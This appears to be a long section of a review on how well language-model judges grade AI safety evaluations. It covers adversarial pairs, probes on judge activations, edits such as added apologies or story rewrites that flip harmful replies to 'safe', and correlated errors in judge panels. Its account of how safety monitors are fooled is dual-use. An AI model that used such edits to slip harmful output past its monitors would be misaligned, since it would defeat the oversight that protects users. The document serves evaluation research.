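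On a sample of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, experts agreed with one another 95% of the time. The best GPT-4 judge of 2023 scored 82.8% on the adversarial pairs, while many judges built on weaker models scored below chance. The open-weight judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested three years later did little better. Although the median judge scored 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs, the judges averaged 45.6% on the adversarial ones with both answer orders taken into account. Always preferring the shorter answer scored 79.9% on those adversarial pairs.

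Averaging over both answer orders lowered the judges' score from .483 to .456. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, a judge that picks by position is right about half the time. Position bias had therefore been pulling the score towards .5, and removing it revealed more of the judges' preference for the wrong answers.

A judge with no information scores about 50%, so a judge that reliably scores lower must be responding to something related to the labels, but in the wrong direction. One reward model that Zeng and colleagues tested chose the right answer in only 24 of the 134 pairs in LLMBar's largest adversarial group. Random guessing would score that low less than once in a trillion tries. Reversing all of the model's verdicts would give 82%, close to the 85% that the best GPT-4 judge reached on the same pairs. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the original model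 scored 68%, the reversed model would score only 32%.

For a single judge, 45.6% on 319 pairs could just about be luck, because random guessing would score that low around 6% of the time. The whole panel gives stronger evidence against luck, since 72% of the 50 judges scored below chance and a second run gave nearly the same average. The judges saw the same pairs and probably share some biases, so they don't amount to 50 independent tests. But the filtering by Zeng and colleagues is also evidence against luck, because selecting pairs that ChatGPT got wrong would not push other judges below 50% unless they tended to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

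*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separated style from content more systematically. Each right answer and each wrong answer was written in concise, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. The prompts include 441 on safety, some that deserve a refusal and some that only sound dangerous. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine combinations per prompt. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, averaged 70.1% over all nine but 46.6% on the three where the wrong answer had the richer style. The higher overall average shows that the model could often pick out the right answer when style did not favour the wrong one.

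### What a probe found in the same judges

A judge's internal activations may encode the relevant difference between two responses even when its verdict is wrong. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the activations of the 50 judges as they processed the LLMBar pairs, then trained a probe on each judge's activations to predict the human label. They tested the probes by cross-validation and trained control probes on shuffled labels.

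| Method | Accuracy on adversarial LLMBar |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, both orders | .456 |
| Always pick the shorter answer | .799 |
| Probe on the activations | .846 |
| Probe after removal of surface features | .686 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | .507 |

The gap between .456 and .846 overstates the probe's advantage over the judges, because the probe was trained on LLMBar's own labels and the judges were not. The length rule is a fairer comparison, since it also depends on those labels to establish that shorter responses are better on LLMBar. The probe beats it by less than five points. On RewardBench 2, the probe scored .907, which was lower than the length-only classifier's score.

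The .686 is therefore the more important figure. Mukherjee and Sitaram got it by using regression to remove from the activations whatever could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and then training the probe on what was left. Each of the 50 judges still beat its shuffled-label control. A subset of pairs balanced for length gave almost the same result, .684 for the probe and .482 for the verdicts. Regression and balancing have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the probe had learned more than to favor the shorter response.

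The probe may still have learned a cue that nobody measured. In LLMBar's largest adversarial group, the right answers came from a weaker model than most of the wrong ones. A probe that recognised the weaker model's prose would do well without checking whether an answer followed the instruction, and the nine features might not capture that difference in style. There is some reason to suspect benchmark-specific cues, because a probe trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2. Only probes trained on several other datasets together carried over to a new one, with a gain of about three points.

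Even if the probe did find real information about quality, the judge may not have used it. If a judge always answered "first", its activations might still contain everything a probe needs to identify the better answer, but its verdicts would be worthless. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the human preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two but do not settle the third.

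They also removed a direction in the activations that encodes length. This eliminated the judges' measured preference for longer answers (from .41 to −.11 on the paper's scale). But agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing a bias evidently doesn't make a judge use better information.

In a safety evaluation, therefore, the accuracy of a probe trained on a judge's activations doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are reliable. A tester could grade with the probe instead, but would have to test it on new data like any other grader, and would need access to the judge's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give.

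### When length is a legitimate cue

Length predicts the label on LLMBar because of how the researchers assembled the pairs, but in other data it can follow from the property being judged. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts that involve risks to children, where a good reply declines, de-escalates or redirects. A panel of three language models graded the replies, and people labelled a sample. Failing replies were generally longer than passing ones, by both the panel's verdicts and the human labels. The researchers' explanation is that models that go along with a risky premise tend to elaborate on it.

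Removing length from the scores here would also remove part of what the judge is supposed to detect. Suppose harm and length correlate at r, and a perfect judge's scores equal the true harm. If we regress length out of those scores, the remainder correlates with harm at √(1 − r²). The perfect judge's correlation with harm therefore drops from 1 to .80 when r = .6, and to .44 when r = .9, even though the judge never used length. Part of the probe's fall from .846 to .686 on LLMBar could have the same cause.

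On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted 98% of the labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed those features, the probe beat its shuffled-label control by only 8.6 points. When surface features predict nearly every label, removing them leaves almost nothing for the probe to detect, so we can infer little from this small margin about how much content the probe had captured before.

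The human labels in CAREBench show that length carries some real information about failure, but not that the panel gives it the right weight. They also pool replies from several models, so some of the pattern may come from differences between models. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote longer replies overall and had the highest failure rate, at 58%. A tester could check the panel by fitting two regressions on length to the same replies, separately for each model, one predicting the human labels and one predicting the verdicts. If length predicts the verdicts much more strongly, the panel may be relying on it too heavily. (Noisy human labels would also produce a weaker relation, and two parents who labelled the same replies had a kappa of only about .52.)

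Krishna-Kumar and colleagues ran a null test in which they gave the panel the same one-line refusal for every prompt. The panel accepted 99.9% of these refusals, which is good evidence that it doesn't fail replies just because the prompt is alarming. But every reply in the test was short, so the test can't rule out a length bias.

Refusal wording can be a legitimate cue too. Ravuru and Srivastava found that an apologetic refusal was always the right answer in the safety category of RewardBench 2. They list this as a spurious cue, but the right answer in that category is the one that doesn't comply, so refusing is close to the property being judged. It is still unsafe for a judge to look only for a refusal, because it would pass a reply that declines the request and then helps anyway, which is a common failure in CAREBench.

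## Does the verdict follow the content when one thing is changed?

When failing replies really are longer, as in CAREBench, regression on existing replies can't fully separate a judge's response to length from its response to harm. An experiment can separate them by changing one thing in a reply, leaving the rest alone, and running the judge on both versions. The verdict should change if the edit affects what the rubric covers, and stay the same if it alters only a surface cue.

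### Two kinds of edit, two measures

The usual measure for edits that shouldn't matter is the flip rate, the share of replies whose verdict changes. Some judges also change their verdict when they are given the same input twice, so the tester needs to rerun the unedited replies for comparison. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts. But it also changed 6.8% when nothing had been reworded, and the average excess of 1.1 points was not significant.

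The flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts changed. If an edit turns ten "harmful" verdicts into "safe" and ten "safe" verdicts into "harmful", the attack success rate stays the same even though 20 verdicts changed. The tester should therefore report the number of flips in each direction.

For edits that should matter, the tester compares faulty versions with sound ones:

Δ = (pairs where only the faulty version is flagged − pairs where only the sound version is flagged) / all pairs

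Suppose we take 20 film replies that keep the ending secret and paste the ending into a copy of each. The judge flags only the altered copy in 12 pairs, only the original in one, and both in three. Δ is (12 − 1)/20, or .55. This equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (15/20 − 4/20), which is Youden's J again, but here the faulty and sound replies have the same topic and style and nearly the same length. For judges that give scores, the equivalent is the share of pairs in which the faulty version scores worse, counting each tie as half, so that chance is .50.

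A judge needs to be tested on both surface edits and real changes, just as a null test needs a positive control. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's rate on one test doesn't limit its rate on the other, so a judge whose verdicts never change under surface edits may still miss real changes.

### Apologies, sources and chatty endings

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested eleven judges from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of completions, each of which three people had compared for safety. The researchers made five kinds of changes: adding an apology at the start, adding a fake authoritative source, adding a closing offer of further help, rewording the text to make it longer, and swapping the order of the two completions.

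The first test paired each completion with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. The second test, which was closer to a real evaluation, compared completions from two different models after altering all of one model's, and measured how far that model's win rate moved. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured whichever completion came first.

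| Judge | Apology, own copy | Apology, win rate | Position, win rate | Source, win rate | Longer wording, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −8 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 | −5 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
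| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | −5 | −1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | −7 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −23 | −5 | −1 |

A score of 97 means that GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy at least 97% of the time, although any harmful content remained in it. Command R tended to choose the copy without the apology.

The effects on win rates are much smaller because real completions differ in other ways, and those differences usually outweigh the apology. When an apology is the only difference between two completions, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every pair. The 97 therefore measures how consistent the preference is, and the 15-point effect on win rates is a better guide to the damage it could do. That effect is still large enough to take a model from an even split to a 65% win rate. Rerunning the judges without any alteration moved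 win rates by at most 0.6 points.

Position moved win rates by up to 29 points, even more than apologies did. Unlike a preference for apologies, this bias cancels out when the tester shows each pair in both orders.

Longer wording had almost no effect on win rates, although many researchers expect judges to favour length. On altered copies, most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a preference for length partly because their longer answers contained more information. The closing offer shifted win rates by at most two points.

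The judges agreed with the human majority between 62% and 71% of the time, but higher agreement didn't predict robustness. Llama 3 70B had some of the highest agreement, yet position moved its win rates by 18 points, compared with 4 for the smaller Llama 3. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases did better than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and position. The researchers chose the panel's members using results from the same data, so it might do worse on other data.

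### The same reply told as a story

Eiras and colleagues changed the style of whole replies by having a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. They used the same 100 balanced replies on which they had scored four safety judges. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the original ones on every bullet-point and story version, and on 99% of the news versions.

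The story style raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate from .12 to .36, or from 6 to 18 of the 50 harmful replies. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the judge had caught all 6 replies it originally missed, it would have had to miss 18 new ones, and a split of 18 to 6 has a two-sided p-value of about .02. But this was the largest change among twelve combinations of judge and style, so it probably overstates the effect.

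Changes in the human labels can't explain it. The labels changed for none of 50 harmful replies, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of label changes is about 6%, or three replies in 50.

The judge's false-alarm rate fell at the same time, from .22 to .14, so part of the effect is that it flagged stories less readily, harmful or not. Its sensitivity, d′, also fell, from about 1.9 to 1.4. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from .50 to .70, but its d′ barely changed (1.3 to 1.2), so nearly all of that rise came from a stricter criterion for flagging. LLaMA Guard 3, by contrast, raised more false alarms on stories. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

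These rewrites were not meant to fool anyone. Deliberate manipulation of the replies made one of the four judges miss every harmful one.

### Newer judges and added text

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed text before or after 600 replies to jailbreak prompts without changing a character of the replies themselves. Some additions were pure commentary, while others made a new claim, for instance about the context of the request. The table covers the 300 harmful replies. A flip is a correct "unsafe" verdict that became "safe", and each figure is the highest for any one addition of that type.

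| Judge | Verdicts that varied on reruns | Flips, commentary only | Flips, new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only rubric | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

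Most of these judges barely reacted to a change of tone. The comparison with the older study is loose, because Zhou and colleagues had judges label one reply at a time instead of choosing between two. A judge may ignore an apology when it labels a single reply but still use it to choose between two nearly equal ones.

The first two rows show the same model with different prompts. The first prompt already included an instruction to grade content and not tone, but switching to a shorter rubric that covered only usable harmful content cut the worst flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. Taking the majority of three verdicts instead cut it only to 18.2%.

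This definition counts only changes for the worse as flips, but some additions also made judges stricter. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught ten harmful replies that it had missed in their original form. A tester who wants to know how an addition would change an attack success rate has to count these corrections too.

### Placebo labels

The prompt can also include a cue alongside an answer, such as a label saying who wrote it. The simplest test is to swap the labels of two answers and count how many verdicts change, which *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) calls the "verdict shift rate". That study also counts how often the judge's explanation mentions the label. If verdicts shift but the explanations never mention the labels, reading the explanations won't reveal the labels' influence.

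*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested five small open-weight models as judges on pairs of equivalent summaries. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program. The researchers then swapped the labels, and in another condition they used placebos, which were credible-looking badges that carried no information. They measured the share of all movement in verdicts that went toward the summary the label favoured.

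Under a plain prompt, this share was 1.00 for every judge with the first set of labels and about 1.00 for three of the five judges with placebos. With the labels reversed, it was close to zero. A judge that followed the labels should have scored high with both the first set and the reversed set, so the judges may have been reacting to the presence of labels more than to their meaning. The share doesn't measure how often a judge changes its verdict, since a judge that changes one verdict in a hundred gets the same 1.00 as one that changes fifty, provided all the changes go the same way. The study reports no confidence intervals for these figures.

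### Did the edit leave the right verdict unchanged?

A changed verdict after a surface edit is an error only if the correct verdict stayed the same, which can be hard to guarantee. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For one edit meant to be harmless, they had a language model pad sentences with filler. Three annotators then compared each original sentence with its padded version, without knowing which was which. In 67% of the first 46 pairs, most of the annotators thought the claim had changed. Their view was reasonable, because a phrase like "as is well known" adds an assertion that is not in the evidence.

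Revising the model's instructions three times didn't solve this. A program that rejected such phrases did, and the share fell to 11%. The annotators still disagreed too often about padding, so the researchers left it out of their results. Some of the length bias in studies that skipped this check may therefore have been judges responding correctly to a changed meaning.

The fake sources in the 2025 study raise a similar doubt. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat them as irrelevant to safety and were puzzled that judges tended to mark down text that included them. But the judges may have been right, because false information is arguably more harmful with an invented source than without one. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues report pure commentary separately from new claims.

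The best check is to have people label the edited versions without seeing the originals or their labels, as Eiras and colleagues did. Edits meant to change the verdict need the same check, because if an edit fails to change the correct verdict, a judge that keeps its original verdict is right but gets marked wrong. Chen and colleagues kept only the 246 of 288 such edits that most of their annotators confirmed.

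### Planted faults

On those confirmed edits, seven judges changed their verdict only 32% of the time on average, while 94.5% of their verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. They changed their verdict more often when "some" became "all" (45%) than when a hedge such as "may" was removed (21%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall rate, at 56%. None of the seven was a leading model, so stronger judges may do better. The low average still matters for judges of this kind, because all seven would have passed a test made up only of harmless edits.

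In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults in the work of AI agents that read and write health records. Each of the 416 faulty runs was a copy of a correct run with one error introduced, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight judges graded the faulty and correct runs separately.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. On faults that left the answer unchanged, Δ was −.01. It had to be close to zero because the two versions looked identical to the judges. A tester who counted only detections would have concluded that the judges caught about half of these faults. When the judges saw the full record of the agent's actions and the data it received, Δ over all faults rose to .75 and false alarms fell to 6%.

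Detection rates alone also overstated the judges' accuracy when they had the full record. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory test, but Δ for those faults was at most .74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, which had little effect.

Judges passed some faults that their own explanations mentioned. Of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, nine came with an explanation that noted a contradiction between the reported value and the record. A rubric that states which discrepancies must count as failures might help in such cases. More evidence wouldn't have helped, because those judges already had the relevant information.

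### Missing facts

A fault can also be an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete and correct version and a flawed one. They added or altered a fact in some of the flawed notes and removed one from the others.

Eight versions of the judge, which differed in the rubric, the form of the answer and the number of calls, gave the flawed note the worse score in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. When asked explicitly about completeness, the yes-or-no judges flagged 40–42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes.

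Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one worked better, though it still missed most of the incomplete notes. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The same approach could suit a safety rubric that requires certain warnings, since the tester can list the warnings and have the judge look for each.

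Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed a check by several models. The others usually failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without that check, the benchmark would have penalised judges for failing to flag omissions that didn't exist.

### A new definition or a new fact

The tester can also leave the reply alone and change the rule. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of "unsafe". One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral mentions of sensitive topics unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard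 one, which suggests that they mostly applied a definition they had learned in training.

Two controls help explain why. When the definition said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges got every item right, so they could follow an unusual rule. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", more than twice as many verdicts changed. The judges could evidently apply the definitions but didn't fully do so when the task was about safety. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try neutral class names and, either way, should test the judge on items where the policy differs from common practice.

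The judges made better use of new facts. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, and adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Giving the judges explanations from other prompts did no noticeable harm. On the prompts in four languages, the right explanations gave no consistent benefit, but most of the judges had probably already learned those terms in training. A low flip rate is a fault only where the right verdict depends on the context.

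Weng and colleagues found judges far more responsive to a changed rule than Alloula and colleagues did. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts on the actions of AI agents, and all but one of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the test items. Weng and colleagues deliberately sampled many cases that people had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, and a judge may follow the policy on a borderline case but not on one it treats as clear. The direction of the changes doesn't show that the judges changed the right verdicts.

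For comparison, the same study includes rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts under the lenient policy, while rewording changed only 3.6% more than a plain rerun did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested, the lenient policy changed 59%, and rewording changed no more than a rerun. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to rewording about as strongly as to a real change of policy.

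## Does agreement between runs or between judges show signal?

Testers often cite agreement between runs or judges as evidence that the scores are meaningful, because running a judge twice or adding a second judge needs no human labels. Editing replies and checking the edits, by contrast, takes people's time.

Agreement between runs or between judges measures reliability. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability as whether the same work gets the same mark from different markers or on repeated marking. Validity is whether the marks measure what they should.

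Suppose two judges are meant to flag replies that reveal a film's ending, but both simply flag any reply longer than 200 words. A tester gives them five long replies and five short ones, and two of the long replies and three of the short ones reveal the ending. The judges agree on all ten, so their kappa is 1, and every rerun will give the same result. But each judge is right about only four of the ten replies.

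A model's marks can also match human marks on average without separating good work from bad. When Yeadon and colleagues showed models marked example essays, the models' average mark for physics essays was 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. But the ranking from the models' combined marks correlated at only .03 with the human ranking. The human markers' rankings correlated at just .05 with one another, so there was hardly any consistent human ranking for the models to match. The similar averages are still no evidence that the models could tell good essays from bad ones.

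### What repeated runs measure

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each word. At 0 it should always pick the most probable word, so many evaluators assume that its verdicts will repeat exactly. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this on aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code did not set a temperature, so its judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Borderline items passed in some runs and failed in others, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs, as high as for a coin flip. At temperature 0, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs.

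*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports the same pattern. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining changes probably come from tiny numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests.

Some newer models don't offer the setting. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped it, and the GPT-5 models that *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tried as graders of student work need a temperature of at least 1. Over five runs, GPT-5 gave 3 of 23 students the same score every time, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1, which can run at 0.

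Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that such small numerical noise can change a vote only when the judge rates two answers as nearly equal. Repeated runs therefore show which items are close to the judge's own decision threshold and how much random noise a single verdict contains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running the judge at least five times and reporting the share of items whose verdict ever changes. Five runs will still miss many unstable items. An item with a 10% chance of getting the opposite verdict on each run will get the same verdict in all five runs 59% of the time.

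A judge with low repeatability can still have signal. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 replies five times, and the replies had three known levels of sycophancy. The standard deviation of its repeated scores rose from .07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average score correlated at about .88 with the true level at both settings. The levels were far apart, which made the task easier. Averaging removes random noise like this, but not structured noise.

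### What a majority vote can gain

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on .2³ = 0.8% of replies and exactly two are wrong on 3 × .2² × .8 = 9.6%, so the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 20%, just like each judge alone. In between, if they return one common verdict on a random 40% of the replies and judge the rest independently, the correlation between their errors is .4.

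| | Independent errors | Correlation of .4 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 89.6% | 85.8% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 71% | 100% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 8.5% | 20% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 11.9% | 20% |

From left to right, the judges agree more often while their majority vote gets worse. Correlation most reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts, which a tester would be most inclined to trust.

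A correlation of .4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority label of 100 annotators. The judges' errors correlated at .39 on average. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

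effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors were independent.

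Kohli chose many pairs on which the annotators were divided, so some of these "errors" are disagreements with a narrow majority. But the result was similar on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the judges provided 2.0 effective votes. Using judges from different developers helped little. The two models in each of the three most correlated pairs of judges came from different companies, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of over 350 models, also found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differ.

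### Unanimous false acceptances

The worst outcome for a safety panel is that every judge passes a bad output. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens when three small open-weight models check factual claims without a source. They made claims false by changing a number or a name, and the table covers the false claims that GPT-4o could detect.

| Changed detail | False claims | Accepted by all three | Expected if errors were independent | Ratio |
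|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18.13 |

The panel accepted false numbers about five times as often as false names. The ratio is higher for names only because their expected rate is so low.

Zhou and Lin used a permutation test that shuffles each judge's misses across the claims, and both excesses were far larger than chance would produce (p < .001). This shows that the judges miss the same claims, but not why; some claims may be harder for every model. Whatever the reason, a tester who relies on unanimity will find that all the judges miss a claim together more often than they would if their misses were independent.

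Checking only the claims on which the judges disagree can't catch errors they all make. In tests on held-out claims, it reduced the share of false numbers accepted from 43% to 20%, and the judges had been unanimous on all the errors that remained. When the same judges received a trusted reference text, unanimous false acceptances fell to zero in both sets. But references can also mislead a panel. On a control set of self-contradictory claims, the panel accepted 14% of the false claims when it always had references, but only 1% without them.

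### A panel that agreed more than the examiners

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar-exam questions. All six had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was .77 among the models and .36 among the examiners.

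The whole gap comes from one of the three questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models are more consistent graders. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both panels had an alpha of .75. On the remaining question, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how many marks to deduct for this. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, the other two gave them 6 to 8, and the models gave them 5.5 to 7.

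The models therefore agreed with each other more than the examiners did only where the rules left the right score open. Agreement there can't show accuracy, because there is no settled score to match. When the researchers extended the panel to 26 models, 22 scored near the two lenient examiners and none consistently took the strict view. The models may share a lenient habit from similar training, or the lenient reading may be the more natural one. Three examiners are too few to tell which. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that anyone who picks a judge for its agreement with the human average will filter out judges that take the minority view.

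The models may also have agreed because they all followed the same reference answer. When the researchers withheld it from the models, alpha fell to .47, so it probably accounts for a good part of the agreement. The rest could come from legal knowledge, the grading rules or a shared preference for fluent prose, and alpha can't separate these. The .47 also doesn't show that models without the reference answer agree more than examiners who have it, because with only 15 answers, the 95% interval around the examiners' alpha of .36 runs from −.09 to .71.

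### Agreement that depends on the question

A panel of judges can agree about one kind of harm and not another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered yes-or-no questions about replies from GPT-4o mini. Some prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Others concerned violence and similarly overt harms. These are the English results, with raw agreement followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

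| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74%, −.04 | 92%, .60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8%, .40 | 95%, .90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82%, .13 | 81%, .52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85%, .19 | 54%, .03 |

The judges agreed on whether the advice was safe no more than chance would predict. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. This disagreement is about what "safe" means, and a majority vote would hide it without resolving it.

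GPT-4o mini, grading its own replies, gave every advice reply the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent across translations but didn't distinguish safe advice from unsafe. The study had no human labels, so even the alpha of .60 for violence doesn't show that the judges were right.

### The case for panels

A panel is still a sensible choice when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, but identifying that judge requires labels. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge. Panels can also dilute biases that point in different directions, although apologies still swayed the three-judge panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

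Disagreement is also useful for choosing which items people should review. In Kohli's data, the majority was right on 91% of unanimous items but on only 63% of the others. Yeadon and colleagues tested this approach on 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most with a single correct answer. The 20% of answers on which a panel of five models disagreed most contained 59% of the panel's total marking error. Sending those answers to human markers would leave an average error of 6.5% of the available marks on the rest, compared with 12.7% across all answers.

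The same method did no better than random selection on scientific plots, and worse on essays. It seems to work when disagreement means that some judge has made a definite mistake, which is true for "Did the reply reveal the ending?" but may not be for "How harmful is this reply?" Even on the physics questions, reviewing disagreements would miss the 13 answers that all five models gave full marks and the human markers scored zero, and the 9 that all five models scored zero and the markers gave full marks.

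### Screening judges without ground truth

Disagreement between judges can establish a minimum error rate. If each reply has one correct yes-or-no verdict, exactly one judge is wrong whenever two disagree, so two judges that disagree on a share d of the replies have an average error rate of at least d/2. The six judges above disagreed in 26% of comparisons about whether advice was safe, so their average error rate was at least 13%, whichever definition of "safe" is correct.

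Judges can agree perfectly and still all be wrong. If every judge reversed all its verdicts, each measure of agreement between them would stay the same, but an accuracy of 80% would become 20%. To infer accuracy from agreement, a tester must also assume something about the judges, usually that they are right more often than wrong. That assumption was false for the judges that averaged 45.6% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Many methods also assume that judges' errors are independent given the true label, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that ignoring dependence can produce confidently wrong labels.

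Adding controlled changes, such as swapping the answers, helps somewhat. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rate the risk that each panel verdict is wrong without using labels. Their score combines the panel's uncertainty, each judge's departure from what the other judges' responses predict and, where available, the effect of controlled changes. Across five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong on 19–37% of all items and on 6–24% of the half rated least risky. Swapping the answers can expose a position bias that all the judges share, but verdicts based on a shared preference that none of the changes affects will still look safe.

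Screening is most useful for finding judges that are plainly unfit. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) look for missing or constant scores, compare local judges with commercial ones, and check whether judges favour models from their own family. In a trial on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, they found that some coaching replies had been cut off and that one judge reported invented facts without support from any other judge. Without an expert's grade, nobody can tell whether that judge raised false alarms or was the only one to notice real errors.

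DeShong and colleagues compare local judges with commercial ones and keep a local judge if the test detects no difference in agreement. A judge passes more easily when the sample is small, and they caution that passing is not evidence of equivalence. They also acknowledge that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be inaccurate. Their procedure therefore ends with independent grading by experts, which they have not yet done.

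## Which alignment benchmarks turned out to reward length or style?

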